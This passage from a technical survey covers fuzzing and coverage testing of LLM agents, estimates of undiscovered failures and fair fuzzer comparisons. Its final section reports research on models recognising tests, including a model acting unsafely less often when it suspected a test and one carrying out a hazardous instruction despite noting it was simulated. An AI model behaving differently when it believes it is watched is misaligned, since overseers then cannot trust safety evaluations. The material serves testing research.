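| Parameter classes | The first request with a repeating date | Misses errors that depend on a combination |
| Tools reached | The first call to `transfer_funds` | One trivial call covers the whole tool |
| Tool sequences | The first run with two lookups before a payment | Ignores the arguments |
| Distinct traces | Any new call, argument or message | Nearly every run counts as new |
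| Written rules | The first case to which a rule applies | Misses behaviour that nobody wrote down |

Little evidence shows that these measures help to find faults. For parameter classes, that evidence comes mainly from ordinary software. *TAI3* showed that existing benchmarks leave many classes untested, but it did not show that covering more of them finds more faults than running the same number of other tests.

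*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* provides more direct evidence for tools. Its tests reached 54 of 75 permitted connections between agents and tools. Tests of 248 forbidden connections produced 23 calls that the rules didn't allow, so aiming at untested connections exposed faults. According to the paper, even full coverage doesn't show that the agent behaves correctly. *AgentAssay* combines tool coverage with four other measures, including the paths taken and values near a limit.

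Sequences of tool calls are easy to record, and *VeriGrey* (2026) uses them to choose which inputs to vary. The banking assistant would soon stop producing new sequences, because two tools and at most four calls allow only 30. Distinct traces have the opposite problem, because a trace counts as new even if the only change is a payment of 51 euros instead of 50. Replacing each value with its parameter class would give a measure between the two. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes defining adequate coverage of traces as an open problem.

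Tan and colleagues measured coverage of written rules. Under one rule, an agent that adds calculated values to a spreadsheet must use Excel formulas. A run covers this rule only if the agent adds such values, and it passes if the agent uses formulas for them. Runs on the benchmark SkillsBench covered only 39% to 46% of the rules on average. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with people on 89% of a sample.

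The clearest link between coverage and faults comes from research on testing programs written by a model. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) measured how much of a prompt the tests of the resulting code covered. Using this measure to guide test generation found over 30% more faults than using code coverage. The result may not carry over to tool calls. A tester could check this by comparing coverage and faults found across test suites of equal size. If the sizes differed, almost any coverage measure would look useful, because larger suites both cover more and find more faults.

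### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats fuzzing like a survey of species in a rainforest. If many species have turned up only once, the next animal could easily belong to a new one. The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise:

chance that the next case shows a new kind = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 cases, the estimated chance that the next case reveals a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is because 12 of the 1,000 cases showed a kind of failure that none of the other 999 did, so each of those 12 would have been a discovery if it had come last. At that rate, a new kind should appear after about 83 more cases on average.

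Böhme ran AFL on an image library and counted paths through the program instead of failures. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared only once in 63.6 million inputs, which gives an estimated rate of one new path per 142,000 inputs. After a day, the rate was about one per 1.3 million. AFL had found no crash, and the chance of a new path gave an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

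With 1,000 cases the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee for N independent cases, which holds with probability 1 − γ:

error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the limit is 16 percentage points, so the true chance is only guaranteed to be below about 17%. This is a worst case. The typical error is far smaller, since a count of around 12 usually varies by three or four, or 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of 1,000 cases.

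The estimate also depends on the grouping. If five of the 12 kinds that appeared once turn out to have the same cause, only seven such kinds remain, and the estimate falls to 0.7%. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) expresses scepticism about such statistics for this reason, and because fuzzing results aren't independent.

Test cases are not independent if the fuzzer learns from its results. Suppose case 417 exposes a new kind of failure and the fuzzer then writes 20 variations on it. If one of them fails in the same way, that kind no longer counts as seen once, so the estimated chance of another discovery falls. But the true chance may have risen, because the variations can make related failures easier to reach. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially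 understate the risk in such campaigns. A tester who relies on them might stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

A different error arises when one run reveals several new elements at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run enters a new part of a program and raises the number of elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one element seen only once, which gives 3/100. Likewise, an agent's run that includes a new tool sequence and two new parameter classes should count once.

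Corrections for adaptive fuzzing are still inaccurate. On eight programs, one existing estimator was typically too low by a factor of more than 2,000, while Lee and Böhme's best version was about 30 times too high. It is simpler to run a separate batch of cases from a fixed generator, without feedback, and calculate the estimate from those.

Even an accurate estimate applies to the fuzzer's cases, not to users' requests. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people testing a product before its release. There, a result of 1.2% would be an estimate of the chance that the next user encounters an unknown fault, if the testers use the product as customers would.

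### Comparing fuzzers fairly

Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Their own tests compared AFL with a variant, AFLFast, and show how easily the result can change:

| What changed | Program | AFL crashes | AFLFast crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each | nm | About 1,200 | About 800 |
| Median of 30 runs | nm | 400 | About 1,250 |
| Small set of starting inputs instead of an empty file | nm | 23 | 24 |
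| Stopped after 13 hours | gif2png | 0 | Nearly 40 |
| Stopped after 24 hours | gif2png | 39 | 52 |

They therefore recommend repeated runs with a statistical test, several sets of starting inputs, runs of at least 24 hours, and counts of verified bugs instead of crashes. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 later papers and found that many still ignored the advice on statistics. They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers but couldn't fully support the claims.

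Comparisons of agent fuzzers should also use the same model version, tools, initial data and oracle for each fuzzer. To obtain verified failures, the tester can restore faults that developers have already fixed, such as an unclear tool description. Schloegel and colleagues advise against artificial faults because they are often too easy to find.

An equal budget is harder to define, because many fuzzers use models themselves. Suppose one fuzzer makes one model call to write a request, three to run the agent and one to judge the result. Another writes five rewordings, checks the meaning of each and runs only the best:

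| Fuzzer | Model calls per case | Cases for 7,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 1,400 |
| Selective | 5 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 14 | 500 |

If a simple fuzzer and a selective one each ran 500 cases and the selective one found twice as many failures, it would look better. But the simple fuzzer uses fewer calls per case. If each made 7,000 calls, the simple one would find more failures, as long as it kept finding them at the same rate. Calls also differ in length and price, so a comparison should report tokens and money too.

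Repeating a fuzzing campaign is expensive. *ChainFuzzer* used 120.8 million tokens in one campaign, so 30 campaigns would take about 3.6 billion. Running several campaigns with small budgets would at least show how much the results vary. Testers can save money by checking the harness with a simulated model first, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) suggests, and using the live model only for the comparison.

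### Realistic requests and recognised tests

A request can read naturally even if users rarely send it. Zhao suggests collecting alternative wordings from users' own edits or asking people to phrase a task. The best check is whether failure rates on the generated requests predict failures in later use.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so during a task. But *EvalDetectBench* also cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test.

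In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some tasks could both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model noted that it was in a simulated test and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

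If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness.

Most of this evidence concerns safety tests, where a model can choose to behave well. It is less clear that recognising a test would help an agent work out the right Friday, although the agent might check its work more carefully. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reduces the problem by using realistic files, tools and tasks, and recording any mention of a test. The bank could also run the same requests twice, once with an obviously artificial address book and once with a realistic one, and compare the failure rates.
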